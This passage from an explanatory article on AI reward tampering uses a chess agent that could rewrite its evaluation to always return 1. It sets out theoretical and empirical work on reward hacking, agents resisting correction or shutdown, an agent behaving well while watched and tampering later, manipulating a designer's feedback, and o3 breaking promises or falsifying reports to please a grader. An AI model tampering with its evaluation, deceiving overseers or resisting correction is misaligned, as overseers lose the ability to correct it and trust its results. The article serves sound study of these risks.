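The constant reward applies only after the chess agent has typed the command. To describe the edit itself, we can treat the agent's code as part of the state of the world. The score returned by the current code is then a single fixed function of that state, accurate while the code is intact and always 1 afterwards. This function ranks typing the command above playing good chess, and the true reward ranks them the other way, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues likewise treat reward tampering as a special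 case of reward hacking.

### Causal or adversarial

A function change can also count as extremal if the code is treated as part of the state. States with edited code are a region where M and G are unrelated, and selection for high scores leads there. This classification suits a process that randomly generates many versions of a program and keeps the highest scorers, including one that happens to have broken its scoring code.

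The causal variant fits better when a single agent deliberately edits its own evaluation. This is metric manipulation, because the same actor relies on the metric M and changes it. If the agent wants the goal G, the edit is a mistake, as it would be for a dieter to adjust the bathroom scales.

The classification changes if the designer and the agent have different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the teacher in their example is the regulator, and that a teacher who was only an agent would be a different case. If a head teacher pays bonuses for good grades and a teacher alters grades to get a bonus, the failure is adversarial. It is also adversarial if a chess agent aims for high scores when its designer wants good chess.

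However, the two labels are compatible, because "causal" describes how the measure fails and "adversarial" explains why someone would make it fail. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra story, the regulator's incentive adds M to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds another way to raise M. They classify this as adversarial, but describe the agent's behavior as metric manipulation. Manheim makes a similar point in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of the four variants. He argues that failures with several agents are single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination.

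According to the critique, "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The critique tentatively defines wireheading as the adversarial case in which an agent has so much influence over reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. It also raises the question of how this differs from executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae inflating reported earnings to get bonuses. The executives' behaviour is input tampering, because they falsified the figures that went into the bonus formula. An auditor who corrected the earnings could recalculate the bonuses. If the executives had instead rewritten the formula to pay the full bonus every year, which would also be adversarial, correcting the earnings would have made no difference until someone restored the formula.

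A self-grading model that becomes lenient during training fits the adversarial label poorly, because nothing in the process needs an aim that conflicts with the designer's. It is closer to another of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, in which the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, here the model's parameters.

Other authors classify these cases differently. Gao and colleagues classify any active manipulation of the proxy by the policy as adversarial. They did not expect to see it in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak. They warned that the trends they found might not hold once models became capable of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats flattery, padded answers and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting the same gap between proxy and true reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated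 Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than of the agents. These last two approaches work well when the evaluator is fixed, but an agent that can replace the evaluator can create a gap that did not exist when the designer checked.

### From gaming an evaluation to weakening it

Wang and Huang, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use an economic model to distinguish agents that work around an evaluation from agents that weaken it. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom of employees with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. In the new version, an agent's work has N qualities, the evaluation covers K of them, and the agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N. Its behaviour depends partly on the reward and partly on how far it has adopted the designer's values:

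weight on an evaluated quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on any other quality = (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the influence of the reward.

Suppose a program's speed and security are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only speed. Let both true values and the reward for speed be 1, let the reward's influence, λ, be 0.5, and suppose each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into speed and 20% into security. An equal split would be best, so the designer loses about 5% of the achievable value. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%. Wang and Huang prove that the designer always loses something when the evaluation leaves out any quality and the reward has some influence. They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain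 tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

Wang and Huang call the case where the evaluation is fixed the Goodhart regime. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess. They conjecture that agents enter this second regime above some level of capability. They reason that as an agent becomes more capable, additional effort on real quality brings smaller gains, until obscuring the work brings a larger gain. Beyond that point, a more capable agent might produce worse results for the designer. Their argument for this transition is partial and relies on stronger assumptions than their main results. They have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation behaves as the argument requires.

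The chess agent doesn't fit either regime. Wang and Huang describe an agent that can modify its own evaluation as an extension of their model, but their definition of the Campbell regime excludes changes to the evaluator's code. Such a change may also not require the trade-off behind their threshold, because typing "return 1" takes the chess agent a single move. The agent would only need to find the command and want to use it.

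With the edit added to the model, the score is constant and rewards no quality, so every r is zero and every weight becomes (1 − λ)w. These weights are in the same proportions as the true values, so the agent now divides its effort equally between speed and security, as the designer wanted. The evaluation can't distort the agent's choices because it no longer influences them. This result assumes that the agent always uses its whole effort budget and that it has adopted some of the designer's values. If the agent preferred to exert less effort, it would have almost no reason to work when λ is close to 1.

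## Would an agent choose to make its own goal trivial?

A chess agent that has found the "return 1" command still needs a reason to type it. The argument that it has one is short:

1. The agent can replace its evaluation function.
2. It knows this, and knows what the replacement would do.
3. It values each possible future by the score it will assign to that future when the time comes.
4. It chooses the action that leads to the future it values most.
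5. Therefore, it installs a function that always returns the maximum score.

No function can produce a higher total than one that always returns 1, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. The main dispute is about the third premise. The first two concern the agent's abilities and become more plausible as agents become more capable, and the fourth only states that the agent maximises something.

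That premise is easy to overlook because it usually makes no difference. An agent whose evaluation function stays the same will give a future the same score later as it would today. If the function changes, the two scores can differ, and expected utility theory doesn't settle which one should count because it assumes the agent has a single utility function.

### The reply from goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent deciding whether to change its goal has to judge the change by its current goal. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. After the change, the agent would rate a bonfire highly, but while it is considering the suggestion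 it still loves books and rates that future as terrible. In Omohundro's words, the way to maximise your utility is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility". By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to win at chess should not change itself so that it no longer has a reason to win.

Omohundro thought that such an agent would still modify itself, but cautiously. A faster algorithm would benefit it for as long as it existed, but an accidental change to its goals could do harm for just as long. It would therefore study itself closely before changing anything, and write out its goals explicitly so that later versions knew what to preserve. Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-modification by making an agent averse to it, since the agent might build a second agent to do the work.

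There are exceptions. An agent might adopt a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating harms it, in order to deter attackers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses bargaining motives of this kind. However, this agent changes its goal because its present goal favours the change, so it doesn't satisfy the third premise either.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already built the idea into a design. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. Before it makes a rewrite, it must prove that doing so now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. It can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A chess-playing Gödel machine could therefore install "return 1" only if it proved that it would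 win more games with a utility function that ignored winning.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gave a short proof of goal preservation. In Hibbard's model, a policy chooses both an action and the policy to use next, and the agent starts with a policy that always chooses the most valuable pair. Suppose that switching to a different policy were strictly better at some point. The new policy would then have to do better after at least one possible next observation. But the original policy can also do anything the new one could do after that observation, including switching again. Since the original policy by definition chooses the best available option, the new one can't do better. Hibbard concluded that the agent would not choose to change its utility function or discount factor.

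The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only if the change is a strict improvement, so it stays as it is when the options tie. Hibbard considered this reasonable because there is no point in making an effort for no gain. But Everitt and colleagues observed in their 2016 paper that his result also holds for agents that overlook the effects of self-modification. Such an agent rates a disastrous edit exactly as highly as no edit, so only the assumption about ties prevents it from making the edit.

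### Three ways to value a future

The 2016 paper turns the disagreement over the third premise into three formulas. As before, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function to use from the next step on. Let uₖ be the utility function in place at step k, and πₖ the policy that is best according to it. Let hₖ be everything that has happened in the world by the end of step k, leaving out the edits. At the first step, the agents maximise the expected values of these totals:

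Hedonistic: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, assuming that π₁ chooses every action

Ignorant: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, assuming that π₁ chooses every action

Realistic: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, assuming that π₁ chooses the first action, π₂ the second, and so on

The hedonistic agent satisfies the third premise, because it scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents score outcomes with their current function and differ only in their forecasts. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself, an assumption typical of designs that treat the agent as separate from the world. The realistic agent recognizes that changing its utility function would change how it acts.

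A reader's comment on Heinisch's earlier online essay, *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes a small game that distinguishes all three. The agent chooses A or B twice. Under its present utility function, AA is worth 10, BB is worth 1, BA is worth 0 and AB is worth −1. The agent knows that a program will swap the values of AA and AB between the two choices.

An ignorant agent chooses A and expects to choose A again. By then it has the new function, so it chooses B and ends up with AB, the worst result by its original standard. A hedonistic agent also chooses A and then B, but it plans to, because AB will be worth 10 under the new function. A realistic agent works out that it will choose B in the second round whatever it does in the first, so it chooses B in the first round too and accepts a result worth 1.

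### Three chess agents

In that game the agent has no choice about the change, but the chess agent does. Suppose that each step is a whole game, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and that γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. After the edit it has no reason to prefer one move to another, and it wins 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that the command works only once, at the start of the first game, and that nobody can undo the edit.

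If the agent leaves its function alone, all three calculations give 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. They give different values for the edit:

- The hedonistic agent counts every game as 1, including the first, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 is more than 6, it makes the edit.
- The ignorant agent expects to go on winning 60% of its games and to value them as it does now. It gets 6 either way, so whether it makes the edit depends on how it breaks ties.
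- The realistic agent still plays the first game to win, since the edit affects its choices only from the second game on. After that it expects to win 10%. The total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so it leaves its function alone.

The hedonistic agent could predict perfectly that the edit would ruin its play and still make the edit, because afterward it would score its defeats as 1 too.

The same method gives the value of other edits.

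| New evaluation function | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1 minus the reward | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Half the reward | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The third row, which rewards losing, is the chess version of burning books. An agent that can lose at will can get a perfect score from this function, so the hedonistic agent values the edit as highly as "return 1". It would be equally satisfied with any function it can fully satisfy, trivial or not. It also rejects the harmless edit in the last row, which would halve its scores without changing its play. The realistic agent is indifferent to that edit because it would win just as many games.

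Raising γ to 0.99 makes both agents more patient, but each makes the same choice as before, by a larger margin. The hedonistic agent compares 100 with 60, and the realistic agent compares 10.5 with 60.

### What the theorems add

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that these results do not depend on the numbers. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install "return 1", whatever has happened so far and whatever move it makes at the same time, because the edit achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). This remains true even if the agent correctly foresees how the edit will change its later actions.

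Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the edits they make at one step. The agent's predictions and scores don't depend on which edits it has made, and it assumes that its planned policy will choose all later actions, so both values are sums of the same terms. The danger is that such an agent will damage itself by accident. An ignorant Mars rover choosing between two routes would ignore the fact that one was likely to wreck its computer.

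Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so switching to this successor would lower its expected total utility compared with keeping the current policy. An optimal policy would therefore not choose that successor. Any successor it does choose must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

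This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds however the agent breaks ties. A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster or to halve all its scores, but not in a way that makes it play worse by its original standard. A successor could contain bad instructions for situations the agent will never reach, but these would not affect its actual behaviour.

The good performance of realistic agents is, in the paper's own words, "nearly tautological", because performance is measured by expected utility under the original function, which realistic agents maximise by definition. The theorem is still useful to designers, since it means they don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without also discouraging useful changes. But the theorem doesn't show that any training process produces realistic agents, and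 it relies on assumptions, such as accurate foresight, that may fail in practice.

Both parts of the definition of a realistic agent are necessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent judges the future by its present utility function. An ignorant agent also judges the future this way but is still at risk, as the summary later mentions.

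Goal preservation also has a drawback, because a realistic agent will resist corrections to its goal as well as corruptions of it. Suppose the designer decides that draws should count for something, and that the corrected function would make the agent play more cautiously and win 50% of its games. Under the agent's present function, accepting the correction after the first game is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 6 for avoiding it. The agent would therefore give up anything worth less than 0.9 to keep the old function. *The Veto Variable* infers that an agent has an incentive to modify human control if that control stands between the agent and its goal.

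This resistance may be avoidable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own preservation can be converted into one that accepts updates. The conversion need not change the agent's other behavior if the world would respond to the agent the same way under either goal. The designer would have to convert the goal before the agent had a reason to resist the change.

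### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) devised a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. An agent can have the maximum reward at every future step if it agrees to become a simpleton, a program that always takes the same default action.

The answer depends on where the reward comes from. Suppose first that the world really will provide a reward of 1 at every step, and that the agent's current utility function counts the rewards it receives. According to *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, a utility-maximising agent would accept this offer because every alternative provides less reward. A realistic chess agent would accept too, since its current function assigns 10 to the offer and 6 to ordinary play. Schmidhuber noted similarly that if a task required only repeating one rewarding action as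 quickly as possible, a Gödel machine might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The goal-preservation argument therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its goal, but no reason to stay intelligent if the goal no longer requires intelligence.

The LessWrong entry also points out that an agent could accept by mistake. If the offer is false, a simpleton can do nothing to recover. Suppose the chess agent would get 10 from a genuine offer and 0 from a false one. It should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. That threshold equals its chance of winning a game, so a weaker player should accept on weaker evidence.

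The other possibility is that the perfect score comes only from changing the agent's utility function. Heinisch analysed this version in 2012, four years before Everitt and colleagues' paper, using three model agents. The first acts on its current goals as if they will never change, much like the ignorant agent. The second adds up the utility it will experience at each step, much like the hedonistic agent. The third judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end, and always accepts the change.

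Heinisch's version of the hedonistic agent accepts only if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. Suppose that accepting means forfeiting the first chess game, which lowers the agent's expected score by 0.6 under the current function. Every later game then scores 1 instead of an average of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, this adds 0.9 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 3.6, so the agent accepts. With this scoring, it accepts whenever γ is greater than its chance of winning, so an agent with a γ of 0.5 would refuse. The agent in Theorem 14 would accept even then, because it scores the first game with the new function too.

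Heinisch preferred this model to the other two. The first makes plans it will predictably fail to carry out, and the last changes its utility function to get a perfect score whenever it can. The hedonistic model also seemed quite human, since people sometimes choose bliss over the ability to achieve more later. In the comments, a reader objected that this agent would also seek out easy utility functions. Another proposed a fourth model, which predicts its later choices using its later utility functions but judges the results by its current one. This is in effect the realistic agent, and it refuses the gambit.

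### Life after the edit

A chess agent that has rewritten its evaluation function to always return 1 might do nothing in particular, or it might fight to stay as it is. Everitt and colleagues consider both possible but don't settle when each would happen. The outcome depends at least on how the agent values the future and how it counts the time after a shutdown.

If the agent gives every possible future a score of 1, including those in which it is off or has its old function back, it has no reason to prefer any of them. It would neither resist a shutdown nor try to cause one.

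However, the edit replaces the agent's utility function without changing how it values futures. A hedonistic agent is still hedonistic afterwards, so it cares about the scores it will assign later. If the designer permanently restores the old function, future games will again score 0.6 on average. The agent therefore gives 10 to keeping the edit and 6 to losing it, so it has a reason to stop the designer. A realistic agent would not choose to make the edit. If it ended up with "return 1" by accident, it would judge both futures by that function and give each of them 10, so it would have no reason to defend the edit.

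How the agent scores shutdown can matter just as much. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied death in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and found that rescaling the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. If the chess agent counts every game it misses as 0, then after the edit staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, so it has a strong reason to survive. The result changes if we subtract 1 from the score of every game it plays, so that a win is worth 0 and any other result is worth −1, while missed games still count as 0. Before the edit, playing is then worth −4, so the agent would rather be off. After the edit, every game scores the new maximum of 0, and the agent is indifferent between staying on and shutting down. An arbitrary choice of scale can therefore determine whether an agent with a trivial objective is passive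 or defends itself.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that a reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like a survival agent, one whose utility is 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their example, the agent can set its own reward to 1 at every step by controlling its inputs. The only threat is that the environment might replace its code with a simpleton's, which would set the reward to 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so both agents have the same utility function and best actions. Ring and Orseau suggest that this holds more generally, but the example depends on the simpleton receiving nothing. If it also received 1, as offered in the Simpleton Gambit, the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

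A survival agent may still be active because, as Ring and Orseau note, understanding its environment helps it avoid danger. But it may also stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its code for even one step, it may never try that action again, and so never discover that the action has become safe.

An agent can also have a motive to survive before it makes the edit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward in the future gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people. Suppose the chess command remains available, but the designer watches the first five games and will permanently shut down an agent that makes the edit during them. A hedonistic agent that makes the edit at once gets 1 for the first game and nothing afterwards. Playing properly forever is worth 6, and playing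 five games properly before making the edit is worth about 8.4, so the agent waits. During those five games it would play exactly as a realistic agent would, and the designer could not tell the two apart from the results.

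## Conditions under which goal preservation fails

The 2016 theorem by Everitt and colleagues applies to a realistic agent that always picks the best option, knows what each edit to itself will do, and starts with the goal its designer intended. Real programs don't fully meet any of these conditions. Some shortcomings do little harm, but others can leave an agent with a ruined evaluation function even though it judged every edit by the goal it had at the time.

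### Small errors in decisions

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study realistic agents that make slightly worse choices than they could. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available, counting all future utility at the usual discount. Their main result concerns the value that such an agent has lost by step t because it modified itself, counted from step t onwards. On average, this loss is at most

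min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ),

and some agents come within a factor of γ of it. The first term grows exponentially. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today also tolerates a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

Suppose the chess agent from the previous section, whose best plan is worth 6, accepts any plan worth at least 5.9. It could install a policy that plays to win for 38 games and then switches to "return 1". From game 39 on, it would win 10% of its games instead of 60%, so its future would then be worth 1 instead of 6. Discounted to the start, this loss of 5 is 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09, which is within the tolerance. An agent that could not modify itself would choose again at game 39 and again come within 0.1 of the best option. The modified agent doesn't, because the policy that played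 to win is no longer running.

The problem is worse for more impatient agents, those with a lower γ. With ε at 0.1, the bound reaches its maximum at step 45 if γ is 0.9, but only at step 689 if γ is 0.99. The bound is also an average over the agent's possible observations, so even a tiny ε allows a policy that fails completely after one very unlikely observation.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this much. A designer who valued the future at the agent's discount rate would lose only ε. The result is worrying for a designer who cares about the distant future and uses discounting only to make planning manageable. In this model, the agent can't reliably compensate by taking its own fallibility into account, because its reasoning about that is subject to the same errors.

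Other imperfections don't compound through self-modification. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself, because a perfect optimiser preserves its slightly wrong goal. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With an error of 0.5 per step, however, the agent could lose everything. Self-modification also doesn't increase the damage from slightly wrong beliefs or overly steep discounting.

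### Edits with uncertain effects

A realistic agent can handle uncertainty about an edit if it has the right probabilities. Suppose an upgrade to the chess agent's search code would raise its winning rate from 60% to 65% from the second game on, but might corrupt its evaluation function into "return 1". With γ at 0.9, the improvement would raise the agent's expected total by 0.45, and the corruption would lower it by 4.5. The agent should accept the upgrade if the risk of corruption is below about 9%. If it estimates the risk at 5% when the risk is really 20%, it accepts an upgrade that lowers its expected total by 0.54.

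A corrupted evaluation function is hard to repair. A game-playing agent with a wrong belief about an opening can learn from the games it loses, but an agent with a corrupted evaluation function uses that function to judge any repair. If every outcome scores 1, the agent has no reason to restore the old function, and if losing scores 1, it has a reason to prevent anyone from restoring it. Small risks therefore accumulate over repeated upgrades. If each of fifty upgrades carries an independent 1% risk of corruption, the chance that at least one causes it is 39%.

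The theorem also assumes that an edit affects the world only through the agent's later actions. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. If the chess agent's opponent resigned whenever it saw "return 1" in that code, a realistic agent would install the line to win. It would then have no reason to change back if the opponent stopped resigning.

### Goals that are wrong or unfinished

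The theorem is reassuring only if the agent's initial utility function is right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions rarely are and often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. For example, the designer of a chess agent might reward captures because they usually help to win. A realistic agent would then value captures for their own sake and resist losing that part of its goal, just as the agent in the previous section resisted the new rule on draws.

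One proposed remedy is to make the agent indifferent to correction. In the example with draws, a bonus of 0.9 for being corrected would offset what the agent loses by accepting the new rule, so it would have no reason to resist. However, an indifferent agent also has no reason to help, for example by repairing the channel for corrections if it broke.

Daniel Dewey proposed another approach in 2011, called value learning, in which the agent learns its goal as it goes along. Everitt and colleagues, citing later work by Nate Soares, warn that a realistic agent may have an incentive to stop learning if its utility function changes as it learns.

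Suppose the chess agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its designer wants quick wins and a 30% chance that the designer wants instructive games. The designer will soon say which. Each style of play is worth 1 per game if the designer wants it and 0 otherwise. If the agent's utility function is its current estimate, a quick win scores 0.7 and an instructive game scores 0.3. Ignoring the designer and always playing for quick wins is then worth 0.7 per game by that function. Listening is worth only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, because the agent would sometimes switch to a style it currently rates at 0.3. The agent therefore keeps its current utility function and ignores what the designer says.

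The problem disappears if the agent has a single fixed function that scores each game by whichever style the designer turns out to want. Listening is then worth 1 per game, while ignoring the designer is still worth 0.7. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how to recast a changing utility function as a fixed one and equates the result with Dewey's proposal.

This solution has its own weakness. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that an agent that maximises its reward function while still learning it from a person can manipulate the learning by manipulating the person. Suppose the agent can always produce an instructive game but manages a quick win only 60% of the time. If the designer answers freely, with a 70% chance of asking for a quick win, the agent's expected reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72 per game. If the agent can talk the designer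 into asking for instructive games, it gets 1. The agent gains from this only if the designer's answer determines what is rewarded. If the answer counts only as evidence of what the designer wanted all along, manipulation gains nothing, because an answer the agent has dictated carries no information about the designer's wishes.

A realistic agent may also stop exploring. Designers often make a learning agent try some random actions so that it can discover better ones. These actions usually lower the expected score according to the agent's current beliefs, so the agent has a reason to remove the code that produces them. If it does, it may never discover any errors in those beliefs.

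### Edits that make learning unreliable

An agent can also keep its goal and lose the ability to learn from evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) centres on capacity, which measures how flexible a set of prediction rules is. The paper measures capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. In one example, a learner sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree 9 or less, the VC dimension is 10, so the learner could fit any ten different numbers perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit to ten examples would therefore be no evidence that the learner could label an eleventh correctly.

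Suppose this learner can raise the degree whenever that increases its utility. Each increase might improve the fit to the data it has, but without a limit on the degree, no amount of data would be guaranteed to be enough. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility–learning tension.

Their theorem concerns a strong form of learning, in which some fixed number of examples is enough for any chosen accuracy and confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from. For yes-or-no predictions, with examples drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, this is possible if and only if there is a finite number K such that

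VC(all prediction rules the agent can reach by modifying itself) ≤ K.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the rules the agent can reach, taken together. A set containing a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such sets may be able to fit any data.

Wang and colleagues' proof that self-modification can destroy learnability relies on strong assumptions. The agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity, and an edit that raises capacity without worsening the fit is always available. The agent also approves any edit that provably raises its immediate utility, which makes it more short-sighted than a realistic agent. Without the bonus, an agent could still lose the guarantee of learnability if nothing limited its capacity, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Learning may also succeed without the guarantee. Wang and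 colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning often works far better than such worst-case bounds suggest.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept an edit only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and the new rules belong to a family of limited capacity that the designer chose before looking at that data. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best achievable rate is 10% and each edit must reduce it by at least 2 points, the agent can make at most ten edits. This works only while the checks stay intact. An agent that can edit them may have a reason to weaken them, and a further check on those edits would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

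A loss of learnability would also weaken human correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent's capacity grows without constraint, a finite amount of correction may no longer generalise. For example, a designer might show the chess agent twenty games with corrected scores. The agent could accept all twenty corrections and still score every other game as before.

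### Does training produce agents that want reward?

The hedonistic and realistic agents are formulas that nobody writes into a language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to its rewards, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that the model will therefore come to want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

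In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. It does not strengthen thoughts about the button if they played no part. Once the robot understands the button, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. This last step is the goal-preservation argument again, and it requires foresight, so Turner recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict the effects of pressing it.

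One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. For example, if the target is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things.

Turner limits the argument to methods that directly adjust how a model acts, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Some other algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require a degree of exploration that would be impossible or fatal in the real world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This objection is most convincing for programs that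 choose actions by predicting the reward each will bring, since reward then directly affects every choice.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment and has to learn its goal. If people send the agent a large reward to show that something satisfied them, it may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward.

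In the chess example, the agent's goal could be to win or to make the chess program report a win. Both hypotheses fit every game so far, so more ordinary games won't help the agent decide between them. It could test the second hypothesis by tampering with the program for one game. This would lower its expected score by 0.6 if the goal is to win, but if the goal is a reported win, the agent could then score 1 in every game. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability above 13% with γ at 0.9, or above 1.5% with γ at 0.99. If the agent judges the result only by the reward it receives afterwards, the test will appear to confirm that the goal is a reported win.

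The two arguments describe different systems. Turner's robot acts on whatever training has strengthened, while Cohen and colleagues' agent forms hypotheses about what it should want and plans accordingly. Language models resemble both. Developers often train them with the methods Turner had in mind, but only after training them on text that says a great deal about rewards and graders. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments because reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. On this view, a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is exploiting a badly specified task, and need not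 want reward for its own sake.

A commenter on the follow-up argues that OpenAI's o3 model seems to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what its training rewarded than to what people intended. Other motives would also produce high rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take similar motives seriously. For instance, a model that wanted training to preserve it would do what the grader rewards during training, but would have no reason to install "return 1" if its developers would discard it for doing so.

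*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval normally behaves just like one that optimizes for its developer's approval, because the grader and developer usually agree. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

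One study compared versions of o3 saved early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

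The team also tested harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to users, leadership and a fictional European law, while the balance among those three changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets but mixed in the other two. The team checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

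These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks the grader wants. They don't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because in the promise test the model that sided with the grader also completed the task. Højmark and colleagues also deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both models that value approval for itself and models that seek it for some other purpose.

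The experiment also does not show whether a model whose goal is high marks would change the grader. If its goal were high marks from the existing grader, it would resemble a realistic agent and have no reason to install "return 1". If its goal were the highest number from whatever grader it had, it would behave like the hedonistic agent and install "return 1". Turner's follow-up cites an Anthropic experiment that did offer this choice. The researchers trained a model on tasks that gradually encouraged it to tamper with its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. That supports Turner's prediction for that model, but it is weaker evidence about later models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

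## Changing what the evaluation sees instead of the evaluation

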